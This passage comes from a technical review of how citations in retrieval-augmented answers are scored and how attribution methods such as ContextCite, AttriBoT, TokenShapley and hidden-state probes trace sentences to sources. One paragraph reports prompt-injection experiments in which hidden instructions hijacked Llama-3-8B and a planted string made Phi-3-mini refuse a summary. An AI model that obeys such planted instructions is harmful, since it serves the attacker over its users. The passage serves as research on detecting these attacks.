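| S5, adding up the prices | 0 | 1 | Left out | supported |
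| S6, the origin of Ethernet | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | unsupported |
| Whole answer | 0.25 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.38 to 0.50 | Fails |

The same six sentences and two citations can therefore score anything from 0.25 to 0.92, or fail outright. The difference comes almost entirely from the four uncited sentences.

Several entries depend on the judge. S2 comes before the prices and the sum, so it isn't an inference from the "previous response", but GPT-4o receives the whole answer and might classify S2 as an introduction. ARGUE excuses summaries of cited sentences wherever those sentences appear, so the case for excluding S2 is stronger there. S5 is a calculation and not quite a summary, but an assessor would probably excuse it too. The FACTS labels for S2 and S5 assume that a strict judge accepts the arithmetic, but the answer fails either way because of S3 and S6.

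S3 could also score lower. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes another TREC task, on reports from multilingual news, which counts a sentence as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it. S3 would score 0 under that rule, and with ARGUE's exclusion the answer would score 0.25 to 0.33.

### What a yes-or-no decision hides

LongCite's scoring gives S1 and S5 full marks, as it would "I'm happy to help", but S5 makes a claim that could be wrong. If the model had written that three hubs cost $80, GPT-4o could still recognise an inference from the previous sentences and award the point, because it only has to classify the sentence, not check the sum. CiteEval wouldn't lower the score for this mistake either, but its Response label would at least direct a reader to S4, which gives the prices. A FACTS judge should catch the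 error by comparing S5 with the document. Such cases will be rare in FACTS Grounding, though, because Jacovi and colleagues told question writers to avoid questions that required mathematical or logical reasoning.

The score for an uncited fact from memory depends heavily on the scheme. S6 is a factual statement, but it isn't based on the document, so LongCite's wording does not clearly cover it. GPT-4o isn't given the document, so it would probably treat the fact as coming from there and give S6 a 0. A judge with the document might apply the wording literally and give S6 a 1 because no citation was needed. A remembered or invented fact would then score as well as S4. FACTS Grounding has no such ambiguity, because the models under test are instructed to use only the document, and S6 violates that instruction.

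Introductions can also contain facts. One answer from a LongCite model begins by saying that a government report covers a US agency's aid to Palestinians in the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years, and then adds "Key points include:". This introduction makes a claim about the document that a reader could check.

TREC's rule avoids these judgments but encourages systems to cite everything. One of the 2025 questions was about the effects of sport on society, particularly athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence and business. Upadhyay and colleagues give an example of a fully supported sentence that says little more than that sport's impact on society includes those four things, which nearly restates the question. The sentence earns 1 point with a citation to a document that covers the same topics, and would earn 0 without one.

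Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, used ordinary code to flag uncited sentences before the model revises its draft. Irankhah and colleagues instead deleted citations that a judge considered unsupportive. In development tests, this raised their own estimate of precision from 0.725 to 0.926 and left recall at 0.731. A sentence whose only citation is unsupportive already scores 0 for recall, so deleting that citation can't lower recall. In the answers they submitted, 24.3% of sentences had no citation.

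### Do excused sentences inflate the score?

Xu and colleagues object to giving full marks to sentences that need no citation, because this overstates citation quality in long answers that contain many of them. If $p$ is the average score of the sentences that need a citation, and $f$ is the share of sentences that an evaluator excuses, then scoring the excused ones as 1 gives

$$(1 - f)\,p + f = p + f(1 - p)$$

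An answer with two factual sentences, only one of them properly cited, scores 0.5. Adding three transitions raises the score to 0.8 under LongCite's rule and lowers it to 0.2 under TREC's. The score stays at 0.5 if the evaluator leaves the transitions out. The increase under LongCite's rule is largest for answers with poor citations, since it grows with $1 - p$, where $p$ is the score without transitions.

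Xu and colleagues raise this point to explain a conflict between two sets of results. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, their models LongCite-8B and LongCite-9B had citation F1 scores of 72.0 and 69.2, ahead of GPT-4o at 65.6. On Xu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o was far ahead in the Full setting, which penalises missing citations:

| Model | Sentences per answer | Share without a citation | Full | Cited |
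|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 8.7 | 45% | 0.559 | 0.846 |
| LongCite-9B | 8.9 | 44% | 0.564 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 20% | 0.898 | 0.949 |

The gap between about 0.56 and 0.84 comes from sentences that needed a citation but had none, which lower the Full score but are left out of the Cited score. The gap is not itself the inflation, since both settings leave out sentences that need no citation. If the uncited sentences score close to zero, the ratio of the two figures suggests that about a third of the citable sentences had no citation. The LongCite models cited reasonably well when they cited at all. Across all the models that Xu and colleagues tested, longer answers tended to have a higher share of uncited sentences (correlation 0.679).

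Some of these omissions may follow from LongCite's rule, because Zhang and colleagues trained both models on answers in which introductions, summaries and inferences had no citations. The answer about aid to Palestinians ends with an uncited "In summary" sentence saying that the agency generally followed proper procedures. Under LongCite's rule, this sentence needs no citation because it is a summary. A CiteEval judge could label it Retrieval, because the document supports it, and would then penalise the missing citation.

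Xu and colleagues offer inflation only as one potential reason for the conflict, and the formula suggests that it can't be the whole explanation. LongCite-9B left 44% of its sentences uncited, so $f$ cannot be higher than that. Even at this maximum, full marks for excused sentences would raise its score from 0.564 to only about 0.75, still well below GPT-4o's 0.898. (This is a rough calculation from averages over many answers.)

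Wrongly excused sentences could have a larger effect, because each one's score rises from 0 to 1. If a judge excused every uncited sentence from LongCite-9B, the model's score would reach about 0.91. Zhang and colleagues' judge must decide whether to excuse each sentence without seeing the document, so some of these errors are likely. The change in ranking may also have other causes, because the two benchmarks use different questions and source texts, and Zhang and colleagues' F1 score includes precision.

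## Tracing a sentence to what caused the model to write it

The schemes described so far only compare texts, so they cannot show whether a supporting passage influenced the model. Determining that requires changing what the model reads and recording the effect on the sentence, or inspecting the numbers the model computes as it writes.

### Supporting passages that played no part

Abbas and colleagues planted false facts in the retrieved passages. They chose a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. If the model now gives the false date, it used the passages. If it repeats the original date, it relied on memory, because the passages no longer contain that date.

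They tried this on six open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, using questions from ASQA. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from the model's memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. A citation is therefore poor evidence that the model used the passage.

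The percentages depend on the size of the edit. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, a 7-billion-parameter model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% for shifts of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. The model apparently falls back on memory when a date is absurd, so some of the claims attributed to memory might have come from the passage if it had not been edited.

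Abbas and colleagues also found that NLI models could not pick out the remembered claims better than chance. They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This doesn't quite fit the experiment, because after the edit no passage contains the remembered date. A careful reader would notice the mismatch, and the NLI models should have detected it too. The explanation better fits the ordinary case, where the passage and the model's memory agree, so comparing texts can't show which one the answer came from. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) make the same point about RAG in general in *The Attribution Blind Spot*.

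Some texts influence an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested prompts with hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. The attack worked on Llama-3-8B in 91 cases, and in 90 of those ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the context. In another test, the researchers planted a string of characters designed to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York. The model refused, but ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted string.

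### How ContextCite works

ContextCite estimates how much each part of the retrieved context raised the probability of a chosen statement, which can be any unbroken stretch of the answer. The parts of the context, called sources, are usually sentences but can be whole passages or single words.

The method starts by deleting sources at random. Each source has a 50% chance of being deleted. The list $v$ contains a one for each source kept and a zero for each source deleted.

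The model then reads the shortened context. It doesn't write a new answer. ContextCite only computes the probability that the model now assigns to the original statement. If the statement runs from token $r_i$ to token $r_j$, this probability is

$$f(v) = p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid \text{Ablate}(C, v),\, Q,\, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $\text{Ablate}(C, v)$ is the context without the deleted sources. The query $Q$ and the earlier part of the answer stay in place.

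Next, ContextCite converts the probability to log-odds:

$$g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$$

Probabilities are stuck between 0 and 1, whereas log-odds can take any value, which makes them easier to predict with a simple sum.

After $n$ such deletions, ContextCite fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of ones and zeros. The model has a constant $b$ and one weight $w_j$ for each source. The fitting method is LASSO, which minimises

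$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_k) - b - \sum_j w_j v_{k,j}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term measures how badly the linear model fits. The second penalizes large weights and sets the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

For an example, take the statement "a switch costs $30" from S4 and add a third passage to the invented search results:

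- Passage 3: A switch costs more than a hub.

Three passages allow only eight versions of the context, so the calculation can use them all. The probabilities here are invented.

| Passages kept | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.89 | 2.09 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
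| 1 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| None | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Each combination appears once, so without the penalty a passage's weight is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. This gives 1.77 − (−2.57) = 4.34 for Passage 2, 0.75 for Passage 3 and 0.03 for Passage 1. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the penalty moves each weight 0.04 closer to zero and sets any weight already within 0.04 of zero to zero. The final scores are 4.30 for Passage 2, 0.71 for Passage 3 and 0 for Passage 1.

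According to these scores, Passage 2 multiplies the odds of the statement by about 73, Passage 3 roughly doubles them, and Passage 1 makes no difference. The linear model fits well here. It predicts a probability of 0.89 with all three passages and 0.05 with none.

Real contexts have too many combinations to try them all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 random deletions for one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica with a 98-sentence context. So few can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In theory, the number of deletions required grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. Running the model on 32 deletions still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. However, the model can do these runs in parallel, and the same 32 runs can be used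 for every sentence in the answer.

### Testing the scores

If a source really helped to produce a statement, deleting it should make the statement less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built two measures on this idea. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

where $R$ is the statement and $C_{-k}$ is the context without the $k$ highest-scoring sources. (For a statement in the middle of an answer, both terms also include the answer so far.) In the example, deleting Passage 2 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, so the top-1 drop is $\log 9$, or 2.20.

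The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates all the scores, not just the highest. It takes a set of random deletions and adds up the scores of the sources that remain after each one. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the statement's actual probabilities after each deletion. A value of 1 means the scores put the deletions in exactly the right order. The LDS is 0.99 over the eight versions in the table.

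Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with other ways of scoring sources, including deleting each source by itself, measuring its similarity to the statement, and adding up the model's attention weights on it. (Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's calculation for the current one.) They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, which cover questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat all the other methods on the log-probability drop. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it isn't a dependable substitute.

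*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for ContextCite on 1,000 news summaries by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When ContextCite used 64 random deletions to pick out sentences, deleting those sentences lowered the summary's log-probability by an average of 1.38, making the summary about a quarter as likely. With 8 random deletions, the average drop was 0.88. Deleting sentences selected for their similarity to the summary gave a drop of only 0.46.

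These tests are somewhat circular, because they delete text to judge methods that also work by deleting text. Xiao and colleagues note that ContextCite directly optimises the log-probability drop. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller object in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) that neither measure can detect the errors that arise when a passage repeats something in the model's memory.

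The edited passages in Abbas and colleagues' experiment offer a more independent test because they show whether each claim came from memory. The experiment measured how well various methods separated the remembered claims from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across the six models. Comparing the probability of the disputed value with and without the whole context averaged 0.79. Deleting single passages may therefore be more useful for finding which passage mattered than for deciding whether any passage did.

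### Where deletion misleads

Suppose that Passage 3 instead repeats the price and lists a switch at $30. The statement then has a probability of 0.90 if the context includes Passage 2, Passage 3 or both, and 0.05 if it includes neither. ContextCite gives each of the two passages a score of 2.53, which is a sensible way to share the credit. But the linear model behind the scores wrongly predicts that deleting one of them would lower the probability from 0.97 to 0.71, when it would actually stay at 0.90. The LDS falls to 0.82. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest setting aside a few deletions to check how well the linear model fits.

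Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John, so the deletion removes a fact about Charlie and also introduces a false statement about John.

Statements that follow from the model's own earlier statements are a bigger problem for sentence labels. Suppose a passage gives someone's year of birth and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The method should trace the first sentence to the passage, but it might not trace the second to any source. The earlier part of the answer stays in place when the passage is deleted, so the model can still read "born in 1990" and work out the age. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this an indirect attribution, which their implementation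 would not identify.

For S5, the sum of the hub prices, every passage would probably also get a score near zero, because the model can take the prices from S4 whichever passages are removed. S6, the fact about Ethernet from the model's memory, would produce the same scores, so ContextCite alone can't distinguish the two sentences, which CiteEval labels Response (S5) and Model (S6). Low scores also don't prove that no passage supports a sentence, since the model may have learned the same information in training.

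*Tokengeist* (2026) handles indirect attribution in conversations by working backwards. It identifies the earlier statements that influenced the target, then looks for what influenced those statements. When ContextCite supplied the scores, this method raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest alternative to random deletion is leave-one-out, which deletes each source in turn and scores it by the resulting drop:

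$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

Measuring the effect of deleting each source requires the model to process the context once in full and once more for each source. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) cuts this computation by a factor of more than 300. It reuses the model's calculations for all the text before a deletion, and it tests whole paragraphs first, then examines individual sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. It also uses a small model in place of a large one from the same family. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.88.

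These correlations are high, but the small model could still be a misleading stand-in when the aim is to detect whether the large model relied on memory. A small model generally remembers fewer facts, so it may depend on a passage that the large model did not need. Liu and colleagues also report that their method approximates exact leave-one-out scores as well as ContextCite does, with a small fraction of the computation. This comparison is a fair test of speed but not of accuracy, because ContextCite is not designed to reproduce leave-one-out scores.

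Leave-one-out fails badly on repeated information. If Passages 2 and 3 both give the price of a switch, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values avoid this. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of a source is the average change it makes when added to every possible selection of the other sources:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)}{\binom{d-1}{|S|}}$$

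Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ sources and $u(S)$ scores the selection $S$, for example by the probability of the statement. Passages 2 and 3 together raise the probability by 0.85, and each gets half of that, 0.425.

The number of possible selections of sources doubles with each added source, so nobody can compute exact Shapley values for a long context by running a language model. Xiao and colleagues compute them for a simpler predictor, which stores each context token with a numerical summary of the words before it. To attribute a token in the answer, the predictor finds the stored positions most similar to that point in the answer. A context token gets credit if it matches the answer token and helps the predictor predict that token correctly.

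On a dataset in which people had marked the passage containing each short answer, TokenShapley chose the marked passage 92.5% of the time for the Llama model. But the model may not have used that passage to write its answer. Because TokenShapley never deletes text from the model's own prompt, a context token can score well even if the model wrote the matching word from memory. On the news summaries, the sentences TokenShapley selected gave a log-probability drop of 1.01, which is better than ContextCite with 8 deletions but worse than with 64.

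Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried an approximation to Shapley values that does use deletions. The sources it identified were less influential than those ContextCite found, particularly with few deletions. Other researchers have focused on how much computation attribution takes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns to predict the effect of a deletion from the model's attention weights, with comparable quality and much less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model runs are enough to estimate all the leave-one-out scores at once.

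### Reading the source from inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. If these hidden states differ depending on whether the model is copying a name from a passage or recalling it, researchers could train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the source while the model writes.

It is hard to find training examples whose source is known. Earlier studies used prompts that contradicted the model's memory and noted which answer it gave. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) argues that this method confuses where an answer comes from with how a model settles a conflict. The paper's dataset, AttriWiki, uses prompts in which only one source should be able to supply the answer, with no deliberate conflicts.

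They began with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini choose up to three entities from each passage, meaning named things such as people and places. They then tested whether the model under study could recall each entity without being shown its name. One of their examples is King Henry III in a passage about the Battle of Evesham. There were three tests:

- A dialogue in which Alice describes the king but can't remember his name, and Bob is about to give it.
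- A direct question about who was king of England during the battle.
- The original passage, cut off just before the king's name.

Brink and colleagues counted the entity as known if the model gave the right name in any of the three, and as unknown otherwise. They deliberately made this test generous, because the model would have two possible sources for an entity wrongly counted as unknown.

For a known entity, GPT-4o-mini removed every mention of the name from the passage, so the model had to supply it from memory. The name of an unknown entity stayed in the passage, and the model had to get it from there. GPT-4o-mini removed a different entity from these passages so that both kinds of prompt were edited similarly. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The author of the novel *Frankenstein* is named". This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B,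 Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Brink and colleagues recorded the hidden states at the first token that the model generated and at the last token of the entity's name. Their main probe combines the layers into one list of numbers and turns it into a probability:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad P(\text{memory}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)$$

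Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and the weights $\alpha_\ell$ add up to 1. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training determines $\alpha$, $w$ and $b$. The probe is linear, so it can only detect differences that show up as a direction in the hidden states. For comparison, Brink and colleagues trained a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns.

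### How accurate the probe is

They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, memory and passage. The test prompts came from articles that the probe had not seen in training. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Model | AttriWiki, first token (macro-F1) | AttriWiki, end of name (macro-F1) | SQuAD (accuracy) | WebQuestions (accuracy) | Conflict prompts (macro-F1) |
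|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.918 | 0.996 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.793 |

The neural network was slightly better on AttriWiki, reaching 0.961 for Mistral. Some of this success may come from the wording of the prompts, because classifiers that read only the passages, with no access to the model, reached 0.65 to 0.67. Well-known facts tend to appear in different kinds of passages from obscure ones, so the text gives some clue to the label.

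The probe had not trained on either question set, SQuAD or WebQuestions. Each SQuAD question came with a paragraph containing the answer, and Brink and colleagues left out questions the model could answer without it. The WebQuestions prompts had no paragraph, so the model had to answer from memory. This makes the test easier than the accuracies suggest, because a probe that only detected whether the prompt had a paragraph would score almost perfectly. To check for this, Brink and colleagues paired questions the model could answer unaided with irrelevant paragraphs, and the probe still assigned 92% of the answers to memory.

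They also tried paragraphs that contained the answer's words in an unrelated context. For Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724 and the neural network's to 0.541, close to guessing. Both had probably learned, at least in part, to detect whether the answer's wording appeared in the prompt. This would have been an easy shortcut in training, since the answer appeared in every passage example and in none of the memory examples.

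Each conflict prompt contained a false statement that contradicted the model's memory, followed by a question about it. The label recorded whether the model gave the false answer or the remembered one. The linear probe's macro-F1 was between 0.77 and 0.81, even though it had not been trained on conflicts. An earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues, which had been trained on them, scored between 0.64 and 0.76. The results varied widely by subject. For Mistral, macro-F1 was 0.837 on geographic facts but only 0.369 on companies and their products, a topic that AttriWiki barely covers.

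Knowing which source the model used helps predict errors, but only partly. Errors were up to 70% more frequent when the answer had to come from memory but the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant passage. They were about 30% more frequent when the answer had to come from the passage but the model relied on memory. Many answers were wrong even when the model had used the right source.

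### What a probe needs

A probe detects a pattern that accompanies the use of memory. This is weaker evidence of cause than a deletion, because a probe doesn't test whether changing the pattern changes the answer. Yu and colleagues compare a model's hidden states with and without the passages, but note that their method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". The AttriWiki probe assigns a source to each answer, but its training labels are reliable only because each prompt left the model with one usable source. In ordinary RAG, the passage and the model's memory may both contain the answer.

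Reading hidden states requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use a probe on a commercial search assistant. ContextCite requires less access, but it still needs the probability of a fixed answer under many altered prompts, which the reader of a finished answer doesn't have. Each model also needs its own probe, and an update to the model may require new training data. Adding Qwen to AttriWiki cost $2.33 for GPT-4o-mini and took up to 10 hours on one graphics processor. After that, the probe adds almost no computation to generating an answer, whereas ContextCite has to run the model dozens more times.

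The need for a clear entity is more restrictive. In the invented answer, S6 suits the probe best because "Xerox PARC" is a name, and the probe can read the hidden state at its last token. S4 and S5 consist mostly of prices and lifetimes, and Brink and colleagues excluded numbers and dates when they chose entities for training. S5 also fits neither of the probe's two labels, passage and memory, because it is a sum based on the model's own previous sentence.

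Brink and colleagues acknowledge that the probe labels individual tokens, not whole sentences, and that it performs poorly when a sentence has no clear entity. They suggest combining the readings across a stretch of text. For S3, an average would hide the fact that the hub half came from Passage 1 but the switch half did not.

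## When the passages repeat what the model already knows

The first half of S3, "A hub repeats everything it hears", has two possible sources. Passage 1 contains it, and the same fact probably appears many times in the training data of a model trained on writing about computer networks. Facts like this are common in RAG because search engines tend to return well-known material for well-known questions. Neither a support scheme nor a causal method can determine whether such a fact came from the passage or from the model's memory.

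### One fact with two sources

CiteEval labels the hub statement Retrieval whether or not the model already knew the fact. This is fine for readers, who can check Passage 1 either way, but it may be a problem for the people who maintain the documents. When they correct an error in a passage, they expect the answers to change, but a model that answers from memory may keep repeating the old version.

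In an invented example, a deletion method finds that the model gives the statement a probability of 0.90 with Passage 1 in the prompt and 0.88 without it. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.99, so Passage 1 gets a score of about 0.2, compared with more than 4 for the passage that supplied the price of a switch. The low score has at least two possible explanations. The model may have recalled the fact and ignored the passage, or it may have copied the passage and recalled the fact only when the passage was removed.

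A high score is ambiguous too. If the passage raises the statement's probability from 0.50 to 0.95, the score is 2.94, but the model would have produced the statement half the time without it. Memory may therefore have contributed as well as the passage.

Abbas and colleagues found that a single answer can draw on both the passages and the model's memory. When they planted false values in the passages, their largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the false value but also gave a value from memory and noted that the source seemed wrong in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. This happened five times with Llama-3.1-8B, once with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and never with the three smaller ones. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, which is reasonable because the model did report the planted value, but this classification leaves out the clear role of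 memory.

### When "parametric" means "not in the passages"

Some studies report what share of an answer comes from the context and what share from memory. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 short sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked for an account of its topic. They split each answer into single facts and used a natural language inference (NLI) method to score how well the context entailed each one. They attributed facts scoring above 0.5 to the context and the rest to the model's memory. With 30 or more sentences of context, they attributed an average of 67% of facts to the context and 33% to memory.

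In one of their examples, the context describes the Boeing 717 as a jet airliner with two engines. GPT-4o repeats this and adds that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers. The passenger figure counts as parametric and the engines as contextual, although GPT-4o presumably knew about the engines too. Tao and colleagues intended this overlap. They chose Wikipedia because the models had probably trained on it, and they checked five topics to confirm that the models wrote similar things without any context. The 33% therefore measures how much the models added to the context, and is little evidence of how they produced the other 67%.

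The split can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. If a model would have mentioned the engines anyway, the fact counts as parametric until the researchers add a matching sentence to the context, and as contextual afterwards. This may explain some of the rise in the average contextual share, from 56% with 10 sentences of context to 67% with 30. Researchers could estimate the effect by scoring the answers written without context against the same 50 sentences. The matches would show how much of the content counted as contextual the model can produce from memory alone.

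Much the same team turned the approach into a framework called CoPE, which Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, applied to English, Spanish and Danish. For an answer with $n$ single-fact sentences $S_i$ and a context $C$, the contextual knowledge score is

$$\text{CK} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(S_i \in C), \qquad \text{PK} = 100 - \text{CK}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the entailment score of $S_i$ exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise. PK, the parametric score, is whatever remains. Like CiteEval's Model label, it works by exclusion, and it can include new inferences and generalisations as well as remembered facts. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their classification "behavioral only".

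They chose 0.7 because it brought the results of their new multilingual NLI model closest to those of the earlier English-only one. To test accuracy, they assembled answers from ten sentences in the context and five about unrelated topics, so the correct score was 66.66. CoPE averaged 66.94 in English. This is a good result for the matching step, but no model wrote these answers, so the test can't show where a model gets a fact that is in both the context and its memory.

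Another of their experiments gives better evidence of whether models use the context. They swapped names of people or places to make every context sentence false, across 20 topics with 20 sentences each. The English CK scores of six models fell by only 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 72.1 to 69.4. A model is unlikely to remember invented falsehoods, so most of the content that matched the context must have come from it. This suggests the models also took much of the true content from the context, though they may treat a false passage differently from one that agrees with what they know.

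### Teaching a model half of the passages

Trinh and colleagues instead changed what the model knew. They used multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and two collections of related documents. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on one collection but not the other. Comparing each model before and after fine-tuning shows how attribution scores change when some of the passages become familiar.

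Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions. For each question, they retrieved ten candidate passages from each collection, had GPT-4o rate their relevance, and kept the best three from each. This gave six segments, three from the model's fine-tuning data and three that were new to it. They shuffled the segments, and GPT-4o added linking phrases to join them into one document, keeping a marker on each segment.

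Training raised accuracy on the questions, asked without any context, from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B. Both models started well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they already knew some of the material before training.

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM on these two models and on the larger Qwen3 32B. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps searching in the highest-scoring parts. The team introduced four measures.

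The first evaluates the $k$ highest-scoring segments on the original model. It combines how much of the benefit of the context those segments provide alone (Util) with how much of it disappears without them (RmI):

$$\text{Util} = \frac{A_{\text{top-}k} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{RmI} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{BCS} = \sqrt{\text{Util} \cdot \text{RmI}}$$

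Each $A$ is the model's accuracy with the context named in the subscript. On Qwen3 32B, the segment that ContextCite ranked first had a Util of 0.57 but an RmI of 0.07, for a BCS of 0.20. That segment alone gave more than half of the benefit, yet removing it barely lowered accuracy because the other five segments could replace it. TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of the nine combinations of model and $k$.

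The second measure, CAC, compares the ranking of the six segments before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, which measures how much two lists agree on their top item, their top two items and so on. With the setting Trinh and colleagues chose, agreement on the top item has a weight of one half, agreement on the top two has a weight of one quarter, and the weight halves again at each further step. Identical rankings score 1.

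| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.32 on average. Several of these results are only slightly higher, so in those cases the ranking before fine-tuning barely predicted the ranking afterwards. The third measure, APS, is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, and it ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

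Fine-tuning also generally lowered the scores from the three methods that rely on the probability of the answer. TokenShapley's scores, which come from hidden states, changed only slightly. The drop in the other methods' scores repeats the hub example on a larger scale, since deleting a passage has less effect once the model can answer without it.

Whether the low CAC is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Trinh and colleagues argue that a segment that supports the answer should keep its rank whether or not the model has learned its content. This requirement is sensible when choosing which evidence to show a reader. In their example, a passage correctly states that a command works in an older version of pandas, a data-analysis library. A system might discard the passage because of its low score, although a user would need it to check the answer. But a causal score is supposed to depend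 on the model. If a model has learned three of the six segments and no longer relies on them, a correct causal method should rank them lower. Fine-tuning may also disturb the rankings for unrelated reasons, and comparing the model with one fine-tuned on a different subject could reveal this.

The fourth measure, SSP, is the share of segments that a method correctly identifies as known or new. None of the methods produces these labels, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to convert their scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a segment counts as new if it receives at least one sixth of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the threshold also depends on how well the model can recover the answer without context. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.50 for random labels. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, no threshold did much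 better than chance, so the choice of threshold does not explain the poor results.

This is a striking failure, but the test is harder than it looks. SSP covers only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model gets wrong, so the fine-tuned model needs none of the six segments. A perfect deletion method might give all of them scores near zero, leaving the conversion rules nothing to work with. The correct labels also record which collection each segment came from, not which segments the model used. A new segment may well repeat a fact that the model learned from the other collection, since both sets of passages were selected to help with the same question.

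Fine-tuning is also only a stand-in for pretraining, as Trinh and colleagues acknowledge. They used it because the models' developers don't disclose the training data. A model may store facts differently after three passes over a narrow collection of documents than after pretraining, where it meets the same fact in many forms over a long period. The segments labelled "new" were absent from the fine-tuning data, but the original models may have seen some of that text before.

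### What the AttriWiki probe reads

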